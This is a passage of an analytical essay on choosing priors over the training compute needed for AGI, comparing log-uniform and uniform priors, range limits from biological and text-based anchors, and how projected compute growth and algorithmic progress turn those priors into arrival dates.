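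Norton concludes that equal probabilities are appropriate only for someone who already knows which set of alternatives to spread them over, so an ignorance prior is at best a prior of partial ignorance. Jaynes partly agreed. He wrote in 1968 that "complete initial ignorance" was too vague a phrase to determine a prior, and that one must specify which changes to the problem leave it equivalent. They differ over how easily someone with no information can specify those changes.

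The log-uniform prior is harder to justify when the range has limits, because changing the unit then no longer favors any particular prior. Two forecasters who use different units but convert the limits accordingly will agree even if both choose the uniform prior. To get the log-uniform prior, they must also assume that a requirement between 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP is as likely as one between 10^39 and 10^40, which no choice of unit can establish.

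### Christiano's first guess

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended the log-uniform prior in an online exchange in 2021. If he believed that some goal was achievable with 10^43 FLOP but not with 10^23, all else equal, he would take that as a prima facie reason to guess a 50% chance of achieving it with 10^33, the midpoint in orders of magnitude. More generally, he thought a log-uniform distribution was a reasonable first guess for a number when one knows only two bounds on it, at least when the bounds are roughly this large. He meant the rule to cover the best anyone can do with a particular method, the best anyone can do with a method discovered in the next hundred years, and the mass of a random object in the universe.

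The other participant found this "pretty wild". The upper bound in their discussion came from the compute needed to repeat evolution by brute force, and he pointed out that an even spread over the next twenty orders of magnitude gives a 20% chance of AGI after only four of them. He thought a method derived from evolution was far less likely than that to succeed, because brute-force evolution would be much too weak at that scale. He gave scaled-up neural networks a better chance, but saw no reason why the compute needed for a completely different method should limit what they need or determine anyone's beliefs about them. Their progress could flatten out and never reach AGI.

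He also asked whether Christiano would apply the rule elsewhere. If someone had a weak proof that interstellar travel was possible with fuel Y times as energy-dense as today's, would there be a 50% chance that fuel √Y times as dense was enough?

Christiano accepted the 20%. He called it "a fine prima facie estimate" for someone who considers nothing else, which he didn't expect anyone to do, and added that it was still better than most communities' estimates. He answered the main objection from the history of algorithms, arguing that learning that a very slow algorithm exists is often an important sign that a problem is solvable. Reductions from 10^40 operations to 10^30 seemed routine to him, and he thought the running time of one algorithm was often a useful guide to that of a very different one. He was thinking mostly of traditional problems, such as those on graphs, with inputs large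 enough to require this many operations. The same seemed true of machine learning, though he had much less data there and the examples were less clear-cut. As for the interstellar case, he thought the rule was good for estimating numbers in general.

Sorting a list illustrates both positions. Comparing every pair in a list of a million items takes about 5 × 10^11 comparisons, while a good method needs about 2 × 10^7. So a slow method can be a sign that a much faster one exists, but how much faster depends on the structure of sorting. On a log scale, the midpoint between 5 × 10^11 and the million steps needed to look at each item is about 7 × 10^8, which is 35 times too high. One miss doesn't refute a rule that is meant to be right half the time. To test the rule, someone would have to collect many problems with known bounds and count how often the best method falls below the midpoint, and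 neither side offered such a count. If the rule passed, it would no longer express ignorance, because it would rest on a record of how algorithms improve.

His 20% figure needs a stronger assumption than his 50% figure. The 50% at 10^33 requires only that belief be symmetric about the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, as in Norton's water and wine example. The 20% for the next four orders of magnitude requires belief to be spread evenly all the way to the edge of the range.

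### When Christiano changes the variable

Christiano made his own exception to the log-uniform prior. If he learned that a goal was achievable with 2^(2^100) FLOP but not with 2^(2^10), he would be more inclined to guess a median of 2^(2^50) than the 2^(2^99) that a log-uniform prior gives. That prior spreads belief evenly over exponents from 2^10 to 2^100, whose midpoint is about 2^99, so almost all the probability lies within a few doublings of the top exponent. His preferred guess is close to the median of an even spread over the logarithm of the exponent, which would be 2^(2^55).

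He leaned the same way for smaller numbers, remarking that an unknown number is generally much more likely to lie between 10^11 and 10^16 than between 10^26 and 10^31, just as it is more likely to lie between 11 and 16 than between 26 and 31. A log-uniform prior gives the first two intervals equal probability, since each spans five orders of magnitude. Spreading belief evenly over the logarithm of the exponent makes the lower interval about twice as likely.

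This is a concession that orders of magnitude aren't privileged for every unknown number. Christiano switches to another variable when the logarithm gives a median he finds too high, and he doesn't say how large the numbers must be to justify switching. That is a reasonable use of judgment, but a forecaster who preferred plain FLOP, or who took the logarithm twice, could defend the choice in the same way.

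For the numbers that come up in AI forecasts, the concession barely weakens his position. Switching variables in his original example would lower the median from 10^33 to about 10^31.4 FLOP and raise the chance for the next four orders of magnitude from 20% to 26%. It would also make the answer depend on the unit, since the same calculation in petaFLOP puts the median near 10^30 FLOP. The unit hardly matters with the enormous bounds in his exception, because converting to petaFLOP by dividing 2^(2^10) by 10^15 still leaves about 2^(2^9.9). He could have used this difference to justify keeping the single logarithm in AI forecasts and dropping it for astronomically large ranges, but he didn't.

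### An even spread or a cluster?

A similar dispute arose earlier in 2021 in the comments on *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He argues in the essay that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complex and efficient designs even where a simple one would work almost as well. In the comments, he defended spreading probability evenly over the seventeen orders of magnitude between the compute of one human lifetime and that of evolution.

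A reader asked why belief should be spread evenly over orders of magnitude of compute. He argued that if the hypothesis is that AI developers will succeed by repeating evolution, its probability should form a bell curve around the compute they would be expected to need, and any probability far below that amount should come from competing hypotheses. He wrote that the chance that evolution from scratch would work with only 10 to 100 agents is much closer to zero than to 4%.

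The choice of prior makes a large difference. The log-uniform prior in the standard example gives a 50% probability that the requirement is below 10^34 FLOP, while a bell curve centred on 10^41 FLOP with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude gives about 0.02%.

Kokotajlo agreed about the bell curve for evolution. His even spread was a first approximation to his overall belief, which also had to cover many other strategies. Listing the strategies and giving each its own bell curve would be better, and he thought Cotra had done roughly that. But a forecaster who doubts that the list is complete should also doubt the resulting distribution.

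This is a good defence of a wide distribution, and the gap between the two approaches is smaller than the bell curve for evolution suggests. In Cotra's forecast, hypotheses with medians below 10^34 FLOP have 35% of the weight, those with higher medians have 55%, and the remaining 10% is for requirements beyond all of them. Several clusters added together can look much like an even spread, but that depends on where the strategies lie, and someone who can't list the missing strategies has no particular reason to think their compute requirements are evenly spaced.

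The reader also questioned what extra compute could achieve. With a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime, developers could try a thousand designs that each use one lifetime's worth. He argued that so few tries would be enough only if making models larger had already supplied most of what was missing. He compared this to giving a company a thousand attempts to build self-replicating nanoscale robots with a perfect 3D printer but no good idea of how to proceed. Kokotajlo liked the analogy but suspected that their intuitions about the difficulty differed. The reader still expected AI fairly soon. His point counts against treating every tenfold increase in compute alike, because the chance of success may depend on whether developers spend the extra compute on a larger model or on more attempts.

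### Which symmetries does a compute requirement have?

The requirement doesn't depend on the unit used to measure it, but this fact rules out very few priors once the range has limits. Considering powers of the quantity is more useful, because parameters, FLOP and cost at a given date are roughly powers of one another, possibly multiplied by a constant. A prior that gives the same answer for all three avoids an arbitrary choice between them.

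It is harder to treat the requirement as a scale parameter in Jaynes's sense. In his examples, the unknown quantity determines how the data will be distributed. The requirement R is defined only as a threshold, so that a training run can produce AGI if its compute C is at least R. Multiplying both numbers by ten doesn't change the result of this comparison, but neither does squaring them, replacing them with log(1 + C) and log(1 + R), or applying any other increasing function to both. No prior keeps its form under all of these changes. Jaynes suspected in 1973 that the water-and-wine problem had this trouble. He called such problems overdetermined, meaning that they leave so much unspecified that no solution can respect every symmetry.

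In 1946, Jeffreys proposed a more general rule that gives equivalent priors in every parameterization, but it doesn't help here. The rule starts from a "law of chance", a formula for the probability of the data given the unknown, and its most general form requires that formula to be smooth. A bare threshold isn't smooth, because it jumps from failure to success, so a forecaster would first need a theory of how the chance of reaching AGI rises with compute.

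The remaining claim is that equal ratios should get equal probability wherever they lie in the range. Nuclear TALENT's *Assigning probabilities*, a set of course notes that derives the 1/x density, adds the condition that prior information must not break this symmetry. The condition seems to hold for neighbouring values in the middle of the range, since few people could give a reason for thinking a requirement between 10^33 and 10^34 FLOP more likely than one between 10^34 and 10^35. It is much less plausible over the whole range. Anyone who has used a current model has some opinion about whether AGI needs ten times today's compute or ten trillion times, and that opinion breaks the symmetry between 10^28 and 10^40 FLOP.

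A better argument supports working in orders of magnitude, but not spreading belief evenly over them. In Cotra's formula, the requirement is a product of several uncertain factors, such as the size of the model and the length of its episodes. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so uncertainty about the factors adds up on a logarithmic scale. But sums of independent quantities tend to fall near the middle of their range. Suppose the twenty orders of magnitude in Christiano's example came from two independent factors, each log-uniform over ten. The chance that the requirement lies in the lowest four would be 8% rather than 20%, and with three equally uncertain factors it would be under 4%. The median would still be 10^33 FLOP in both cases, because the distribution would still be symmetric between the same two limits.

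## Where do the limits of the range come from, and how much do they matter?

A log-uniform prior gives no probabilities until someone chooses the lowest and highest possible requirements, and they can't choose either limit from ignorance alone. In the standard example, the lower limit comes from past training runs and the upper limit comes from biology.

### Why the range has to end

Under a density proportional to 1/x, the weight of the interval from a to b is

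∫ₐᵇ dx/x = ln(b/a).

Each order of magnitude has a weight of ln 10, or about 2.3. A range with no upper end, or one that extends down to zero, contains infinitely many orders of magnitude, so its total weight is infinite and cannot be rescaled to equal 1.

Statisticians often use such improper priors because data can turn them into proper distributions. For example, Jaynes's prior for the rate λ of random events is 1/λ. If the first event comes after a time t, the data contribute a factor of λe^(−λt). Multiplying this by the prior gives e^(−λt), and the area under that curve is finite. The evidence about AGI doesn't have this effect if no run has produced AGI yet. It then consists only of failures, which count against low requirements but leave infinitely many orders of magnitude above them. As the upper limit rises, the probability that the requirement lies in the next seven orders of magnitude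 shrinks toward zero. With no limit, any training run, however large, would have zero probability of producing AGI.

The lower limit is easier to justify. If a run of 10^27 FLOP didn't produce AGI, the requirement is probably higher than that, although the run may have failed for another reason, such as poor data. The forecaster's initial choice of lower limit also matters little. Someone who started the range at 10^24 FLOP, Cotra's raw figure for a human lifetime, would give an 18% probability to requirements below 10^27. Ruling those out and rescaling the rest gives the standard example again, because part of a log-uniform prior is also log-uniform.

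### How much the upper limit changes the forecast

If the top of the range is 10^T FLOP and T is at least 34, a log-uniform prior gives a probability of 7/(T − 27) that the requirement is met by the end of 2036. The table compares this with the probability under a prior that is uniform in FLOP.

| Top of the range (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above 10^27 | Log-uniform probability by the end of 2036 | Uniform-in-FLOP probability by the end of 2036 |
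|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 10^36 | 9 | 78% | 1% |
| 10^41 | 14 | 50% | 1 in 10 million |
| 10^50 | 23 | 30% | 1 in 10^16 |

The log-uniform prior is much less sensitive to the upper limit than the uniform prior, but the limit still determines whether AGI within ten years looks likely or unlikely. With a limit of 10^31, the largest training run crosses the whole range by autumn 2032, and the forecaster is certain of AGI by then only because the range ends there. Raising the limit by one order of magnitude matters less as the range gets wider. It lowers the probability by about 8 percentage points when the limit is 10^36 and by about 3 when it is 10^41.

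All four rows assume that some amount of compute is enough. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that no amount would produce AGI with the methods of 2026. The other 80% is spread evenly as before, so the ten-year probability (AGI by 2036) falls from 50% to 40%. Raising the top of the range to 10^44.5 would also lower it to 40%, but the probability would still reach 100% eventually, whereas with the 20% chance it never exceeds 80%. The 20% can't be derived from ignorance either. Applying the principle of indifference to whether any amount is enough would give a 50% chance that none is, and a ten-year probability of 25%.

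Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, made a similar allowance in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He notes that Cotra's projections make evolution's compute affordable by 2100, but he gives transformative AI only about a two-in-three chance by then, partly because some tasks may not be learnable even with large amounts of trial and error.

### Is evolution's compute an upper limit?

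The argument for using evolution is that it produced human intelligence, so a developer with enough compute to repeat it would produce it too. Cotra's anchor puts the compute required at 10^41 FLOP, an earlier estimate that Yudkowsky discusses is 10^43, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, gives 10^45 for Cotra's own anchor. These figures would put the ten-year probability at 50%, 44% and 39% respectively.

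A larger problem is that Cotra counted only the operations performed by animals' brains. Even if that count is right, it might understate the compute needed to repeat evolution, because developers would also have to simulate bodies and surroundings for those brains to learn from. That could take far more compute if the simulation had to be detailed.

Evolution may also have been lucky. People can only ask this question on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here is weak evidence about how often it evolves. If intelligence evolved in only one of every million such histories, developers should expect to need about a million attempts, or 10^47 FLOP. With 10^47 FLOP as the top of the range, the ten-year probability would be 35%.

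Other considerations suggest that the requirement is far below evolution's compute. Developers can aim directly at intelligence, which evolution produced only as a by-product of selection for reproductive success. Yudkowsky also argues that the 10^43 estimate was predictably too high. He says that repeating evolution appealed mainly because it required no idea of how to design a mind, and that as people learned more, they were bound to find a method that needed less compute.

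For readers who insist on reasoning from biology, he suggested a scale running from the compute used by evolution to the compute used by a single brain. In 1960, the known route to AGI that needed the least compute might have been a vast evolutionary contest between programs. By 2021, researchers had gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that reduces its errors. He estimated that this had moved the requirement ten orders of magnitude toward the single brain, and he expected it to move further. He called the scale "nothing but a clever argument" and didn't trust it for predicting dates.

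Spreading probability evenly across the orders of magnitude up to evolution's compute, 10^41 FLOP, gives no probability to requirements just above that figure, although bad luck or an environment that takes a lot of compute to simulate could put the requirement there. It also gives the last order of magnitude below 10^41 FLOP as much probability as the first one above today's largest training run, although developers have had decades to find something better than blind search.

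### The dispute over soft upper bounds

Cotra's other anchors might also provide a soft upper bound on the requirement, meaning one that the requirement is probably, but not certainly, below. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the imagined representative of Open Philanthropy asks whether the report's calculation at least gives such a bound and, if so, how it can be uninformative.

Yudkowsky replied that the calculation assumes the imagined method would work, which he thought was probably false. He suspected that scaling up the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to the size of a brain would stop bringing improvements not far beyond GPT-3's level. If the method would fail, the compute it requires doesn't set an upper limit on the compute needed for a method that succeeds.

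His opponent then objects that if the method might not work, the true requirement could be higher than the estimate, so Yudkowsky can't also say that the estimate is predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and separates his two claims. He thinks the biological calculation provides very little information about when AGI will arrive, and he thinks Cotra's dates are too late because of his own separate view of AI.

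Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that something fairly close to the GPT design would be a strong contender. Once developers can afford this brute-force route, they can use it or any cheaper one they have found by then. He also quotes Cotra, who made the same argument, provided the brute-force route is possible.

They disagree mainly about one probability. If a method would succeed with C FLOP, the requirement is at most C, so

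P(requirement ≤ C) ≥ P(the method works with C).

Someone who is 70% confident that a scaled-up language model would reach AGI with 10^36 FLOP must put at least 70% probability on AGI requiring no more than that. The prior in the standard example puts only 64% there, so that person can't consistently adopt it. For someone who is 10% confident, the minimum is only 10%, which rules out almost no priors.

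Progress since 2021 supports Karnofsky's view that such models would keep improving. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and data, have mostly held, and there has been no paradigm shift. But developers have added new techniques, including letting models compute for longer before they answer, so nobody has tested the old design alone at the scale Yudkowsky described.

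### A limit from text instead of brains

The Direct Approach is an attempt to find an upper bound without using biology. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) start from the idea that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a skilled human's, the model must be at least as competent as that human. They then ask how much compute it would take to train a language model to meet that standard.

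Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's loss is its average surprise at the next token of real text, so a better model has a lower loss. Barnett and Besiroglu use a scaling law that researchers had fitted to language models in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants. Even a perfect model would have loss E, because text is partly unpredictable. The excess loss, δ = L − E, measures how much the model's text differs from human text.

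Now imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely the model and a human are to write any passage. The judge starts at even odds and reads until 90% confident about who wrote the text. Each token supplies δ units of evidence on average, so this takes about 1.76/δ tokens. Human judges are slower by some factor s, which raises the length to about

k = 1.76 s/δ.

To get a compute requirement, one chooses the length k over which the model has to pass as human, calculates the excess loss δ that this allows, and uses the scaling law to find the least training compute that reaches it. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long, and its central guess is that human judges are 53 times slower than an ideal judge. With these values, δ has to fall to about 0.017, which takes roughly 10^31 FLOP under the scaling law.

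Barnett and Besiroglu call the result a soft upper bound because imitating humans may be an inefficient way to match them. A program can play Go very well without playing like a person. Epoch AI's interactive version of the model, released in 2023, therefore multiplies the number of orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP by 5/7, so a requirement of 10^39 FLOP becomes 10^35. The fraction is a judgment about how much less compute other methods might need and doesn't follow from the scaling law.

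The model also has to reflect that the largest training runs at the time, at about 10^25 FLOP, had not produced transformative AI. Barnett and Besiroglu considered cutting off the distribution below that point but disliked the abrupt jump in density from zero that this would create. Most people who saw a run of 10^25 FLOP fall far short would also doubt that slightly more compute would be enough.

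Epoch AI's adjustment treats the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow. The expected number of arrivals per year is (C/R)^0.3, where C is the compute used in the largest training run and R is the compute required for transformative AI. The evidence is eight years without success at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. Before rescaling, the adjustment multiplies the weight on a requirement of 10^25 FLOP by 0.22, on 10^26 by 0.46 and on 10^30 by 0.95. The exponent of 0.3 only controls how smooth the adjustment is, and its authors admit that they had no principled way to make it.

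### What the Direct Approach assumes

The text-based calculation relies on assumptions about judges and text rather than brains. It assumes that the scaling law holds many orders of magnitude beyond the models used to fit it. It also needs values for the length k and the slowdown s, and Epoch AI took its ranges for both from internal polls.

These guesses matter a great deal because loss falls slowly as compute grows. At the scaling law's central values, a model needs about 6.5 more orders of magnitude of compute to pass as human over a text ten times as long. Epoch AI's 80% range for k runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. If everything else stays at its central value, raising k from the bottom of that range to the top raises the requirement from about 10^28 FLOP to more than 10^41, before any adjustment. The upper end is as high as Cotra's evolution anchor. Barnett and Besiroglu propose experiments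 with human judges that could narrow the range for s, but choosing k still means deciding which task would make AI transformative.

Barnett's own statements support very different upper limits. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), he gives about 10^40 FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound and says the method will most likely prove useless for forecasting. In *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (Epoch AI, 2023), he argues that fewer than 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough for a model to write text longer than a scientific paper that passes as human. In the standard example, setting the top of the range at 10^40 FLOP gives a ten-year probability of 54%, while setting it at 10^35 gives 87%.

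He centred his own belief near 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and gave it a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude, rather than spreading it evenly below either figure. If we ignore later algorithmic progress and remove everything below 10^27 FLOP, a bell curve with that centre and spread gives a 73% probability by the end of 2036.

The link between imitation and competence is also uncertain in practice. A reader of Barnett's post asked what would happen if developers had already used most scientific papers and trained later models on other kinds of text. The average loss might keep falling without any gain in scientific ability. Barnett suggests adding perhaps two orders of magnitude because the scaling law came from general internet text, but a fixed correction wouldn't help if the extra training stopped improving the relevant skill.

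Other forecasters probably wouldn't accept the assumptions of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaces some of Epoch AI's inputs with forecasts from participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. With those inputs, the model still implies transformative AI by 2070, but the participants gave it less than a 20% chance by then. With Epoch AI's own inputs, as last revised, the model gives a median date of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030, though Epoch AI says these figures aren't its researchers' all-things-considered views.

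Epoch AI disabled the model's interactive controls in March 2024. Its researchers have since published *GATE* (2025), which models AI automation and its economic effects. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a research page updated in November 2026, covers training compute, data, scaling laws and hardware constraints, including whether growth can continue through the end of the decade. That work is mainly relevant to how fast the largest training run will grow, which a forecaster needs to know whatever the upper limit is.

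## What dates follow from a prior over compute?

A prior over the compute requirement becomes a forecast of dates once someone adds a projection of the largest training run. If R is the requirement and C(t) is the compute of the largest run t years from now, then

P(AGI within t years) = P(R ≤ C(t)).

The formula assumes that a run succeeds as soon as it is large enough. If developers needed a year or two to learn how to use so much compute, every date would be that much later.

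### From orders of magnitude to years

In the standard example, C(t) is 10^(27 + 0.7t) FLOP, where t is the number of years after the end of 2026. Under the log-uniform prior,

P(AGI within t years) = 0.7t/14 = t/20.

If compute grows at a steady exponential rate, a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude of compute is also spread evenly over years. AGI then has a 5% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2046, and the median is the end of 2036.

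For other priors and other growth paths, the chance of AGI in a given year is roughly

(probability per order of magnitude) × (orders of magnitude crossed that year).

Under the log-uniform prior, the first factor is always 1/14, or about 7%, so the timing depends only on how fast compute grows. Under the uniform prior over FLOP, the first factor rises tenfold with each order of magnitude, so nearly all the probability falls just before the largest run reaches the upper limit. Compute grows fivefold in 2046, the final year, so that year covers four-fifths of the FLOP in the range and gets 80% of the probability. The year 2045 gets 16%, and all the years up to the end of 2043 share less than 1%.

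Someone who claims to know nothing about how much compute AGI requires, and expresses this as a uniform prior over FLOP, is therefore 96% confident that AGI will arrive in a particular two-year period almost two decades away. The date comes entirely from the prior's upper limit. If the limit were 10^43 FLOP instead of 10^41, the forecaster would be just as confident in a period about three years later.

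### What happens when growth slows

Nobody could pay for twenty years of fivefold annual growth, so suppose instead that the largest run grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year until the end of 2030 and by 0.2 (about 1.6-fold) a year after that. By the end of 2030 it has crossed 2.8 of the fourteen orders of magnitude, so the log-uniform prior still gives a 20% chance of AGI by then. Each later year adds only 0.2/14, or 1.4 percentage points. Reaching the midpoint of the range takes another 4.2 orders of magnitude, or 21 years, which moves the median from the end of 2036 to the end of 2051.

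The slower rate is close to what companies might be able to afford. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year and their cost 2.35-fold. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as its price falls, about 1.4-fold a year. On these figures, training compute increases 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050.

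In the comments, a reader objected that a slowdown would also shrink chipmakers' profit margins, which would make compute cheaper. This reader estimated growth of 1.56-fold a year, based on the supply of chips instead of budgets. Nesov replied that lower margins would save less than three years, but accepted that the largest budgets would probably keep growing slowly. They agreed on growth of roughly 1.55-fold, or 0.19 orders of magnitude, a year through 2045. Another reader suspected that even this was too fast, since better chips depend on research budgets that would stop growing too.

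The table applies several growth paths to the same log-uniform prior.

| Growth of the largest run | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Chance per year after 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year throughout | 20% | 5% | End of 2036 |
| Threefold a year throughout | 14% | 3.4% | 2041 |
| Fivefold until the end of 2030, then 2.5-fold | 20% | 2.8% | 2041 |
| Fivefold until the end of 2030, then 1.6-fold | 20% | 1.4% | End of 2051 |
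| Fivefold until the end of 2030, then 1.4-fold | 20% | 1.0% | 2059 |
| Fivefold until the end of 2028, then 1.6-fold | 13% | 1.4% | End of 2056 |

The medians range over more than twenty years, although they all follow from the same beliefs about how much compute AGI needs. A slowdown also means that a mistake about the requirement shifts the arrival date by more. If the true requirement is ten times higher than expected, AGI arrives 1.4 years later at fivefold annual growth, but five years later at 1.6-fold growth.

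### The argument for this decade or much later

Some forecasters have concluded from this kind of calculation that AGI will probably arrive either during the current burst of growth or long after it. Carl Shulman, who had defended compute as the main input in AI forecasts, gave a version of the argument in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

He thought it very unlikely that AGI could run on the computing power of a tiny fraction of an insect's brain, and just as unlikely that developers would do no better than brute-force evolution. In the 2000s, he said, he would have had a "pretty uniformish prior" between those limits, with some weight on 10^25 operations, some on 10^30 and some on 10^35. He would then have lowered his probability of AGI in the next five or ten years, because nothing in 2005 looked close to it.

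The compute used in AI experiments had grown by more than twenty orders of magnitude since 1952. A little over half of that growth took until 2010, and the rest took only thirteen years, so the field was moving through the range of possible compute requirements about four times as fast as before. Shulman expected the current scale-up to cover about half of the remaining range in the next ten years or so. He therefore gave about a 50% chance that AGI, if anyone ever builds it, would arrive during the scale-up, and he thought the rapid progress of language models supported this.

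Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024 in an addendum to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He had once thought it unreasonable to concentrate so much probability on the present decade, because people tend to believe they live at a special time. He changed his mind when he decided to spread the uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of over years. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. He expected it to grow by about five orders of magnitude in four years and by more than ten over the decade. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, had delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade at its best.

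He expected progress to slow after the early 2030s because much of it came from one-time gains. Companies can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending a hundred billion or a trillion, but after that their budgets can grow only about as fast as the economy. Chip designers can specialize their chips for AI and use less precise numbers, but by 2030 they will have made most of those gains. Algorithmic research will slow down when most of the people talented enough to do it already are. He concluded that "it's this decade or bust", although he thought people could reasonably disagree about the median date.

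The standard example shows why the median can be far from the most likely years. With the slowdown to 1.6-fold growth, each year from 2027 to 2030 is 3.5 times as likely to bring AGI as any later year, and those four years together are as likely to bring it as the next fourteen. Yet there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives after 2030. The argument is a good reason to assign more probability to each year of fast growth, but it doesn't make AGI this decade more likely than not. To conclude that, a forecaster would need either a range that ends below about 10^32.6 FLOP or other evidence. Aschenbrenner used other evidence when he wrote that AGI by 2027 was on course, extrapolating from what existing models could do.

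Shulman's figure of one half depends on the fast growth continuing. Cotra's evolution anchor is almost sixteen orders of magnitude above GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from 2023, it would cover half of those orders of magnitude in about eleven years, which is close to his estimate. But if the largest run reaches only 10^29.8 FLOP by the end of 2030, as in the standard example, it will have covered less than a third of them when growth slows.

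The conclusion requires a prior that spreads its probability over many orders of magnitude, but the prior need not be strictly log-uniform. Barnett's bell curve around 10^32 FLOP, cut off below 10^27, gives a 19% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. The slowdown moves its median from 2034 to 2042. By contrast, a uniform prior over FLOP gives almost no chance of AGI this decade, and the slowdown moves its median to 2085.

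### Is growth about to slow?

Spending on compute was still rising quickly in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI also forecast internally that its data centre capacity would reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Computing power would grow faster than capacity in gigawatts because newer chips do more work per watt.

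The hardware for larger runs already exists. According to Epoch AI, a data centre at New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a capital cost of $35 billion. A run there that lasted 3.5 months and used 40% of the chips' peak speed, as Nesov assumes, could perform about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the starting point of the standard example.

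The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. To keep increasing the largest run's compute fivefold a year, developers must use a larger share of the world's chips each year or train for longer. Neither can continue indefinitely. If a run used 5% of all AI chips and its share doubled every year, it would use all of them in a little over four years.

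Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, so runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Their length has been growing 1.4-fold a year, and without that increase training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. If runs stopped getting longer at the end of 2027 and nothing else changed, the median in the standard example would move from the end of 2036 to spring 2039.

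Compute for the largest training runs may already be growing less than fivefold a year. Estimated training compute rose less than fiftyfold between GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, which is closer to threefold a year. Two rough estimates are weak evidence of a trend, but if growth is threefold, the median date is 2041 even without a later slowdown.

Epoch AI expects growth to continue for several more years. Its report *AI in 2030* argues that the trends in compute, investment, chips and energy can continue until 2030, and the institute's November 2026 figures support this. *AI in 2030* names a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as credible reasons for an earlier slowdown. Automation of AI research could instead speed up growth.

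Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the economics of scaling, expects a slowdown sooner. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he argues that the gains from adding compute have been steady only because the inputs have grown exponentially, which can't go on forever. He thinks developers are running out of useful gains from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers, still has room for perhaps a tenfold increase in compute before it uses as much as pretraining, and possibly another tenfold after that. Ord expects compute's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", though he doesn't rule out a new way of using compute that restarts the growth.

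Ord's prediction is mostly about how much ability each additional order of magnitude of compute adds, while C(t) counts only the FLOP, so the prediction doesn't translate directly into a slower growth rate in the standard example. A forecaster should give more weight to high requirements if extra FLOP add less ability than people expected, and should slow the growth of C(t), without changing the prior, if budgets stop growing. Halving the growth of C(t) to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year from the end of 2027 is a rough way to include Ord's estimate, and it moves the median to the end of 2045.

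On balance, the evidence supports fast growth until about 2030 and slower growth afterwards, but it doesn't establish how much slower. If training runs grew only as fast as the supply of chips, at 2.5-fold a year, the median would be 2041. The later date of 2051 also requires budgets and chip production to level off, but companies would have less reason to limit spending if their models earned more every year.

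### Adding better algorithms

The estimates so far assume the methods of 2026. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold every year, effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from larger runs and another 0.48 from algorithms. The log-uniform prior then assigns each year a probability of 8.4% instead of 5%, and the median falls from ten years to 5.9, or late 2032. With sixfold gains a year, the median is 4.7 years, or autumn 2031.

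Algorithmic progress also weakens the argument that AGI will arrive either this decade or much later. Suppose training runs grow fivefold a year until the end of 2030 and 1.6-fold a year after that, while algorithms keep improving threefold a year. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then 34%, each later year adds 4.8 percentage points, and the median is spring 2034. Without algorithmic progress, the same slowdown gave a median of 2051.

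*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues, in reply to Ord, that even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy, annual gains of threefold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from hardware would still increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. That is almost as fast as the growth the standard example assumes for physical compute alone during the boom.

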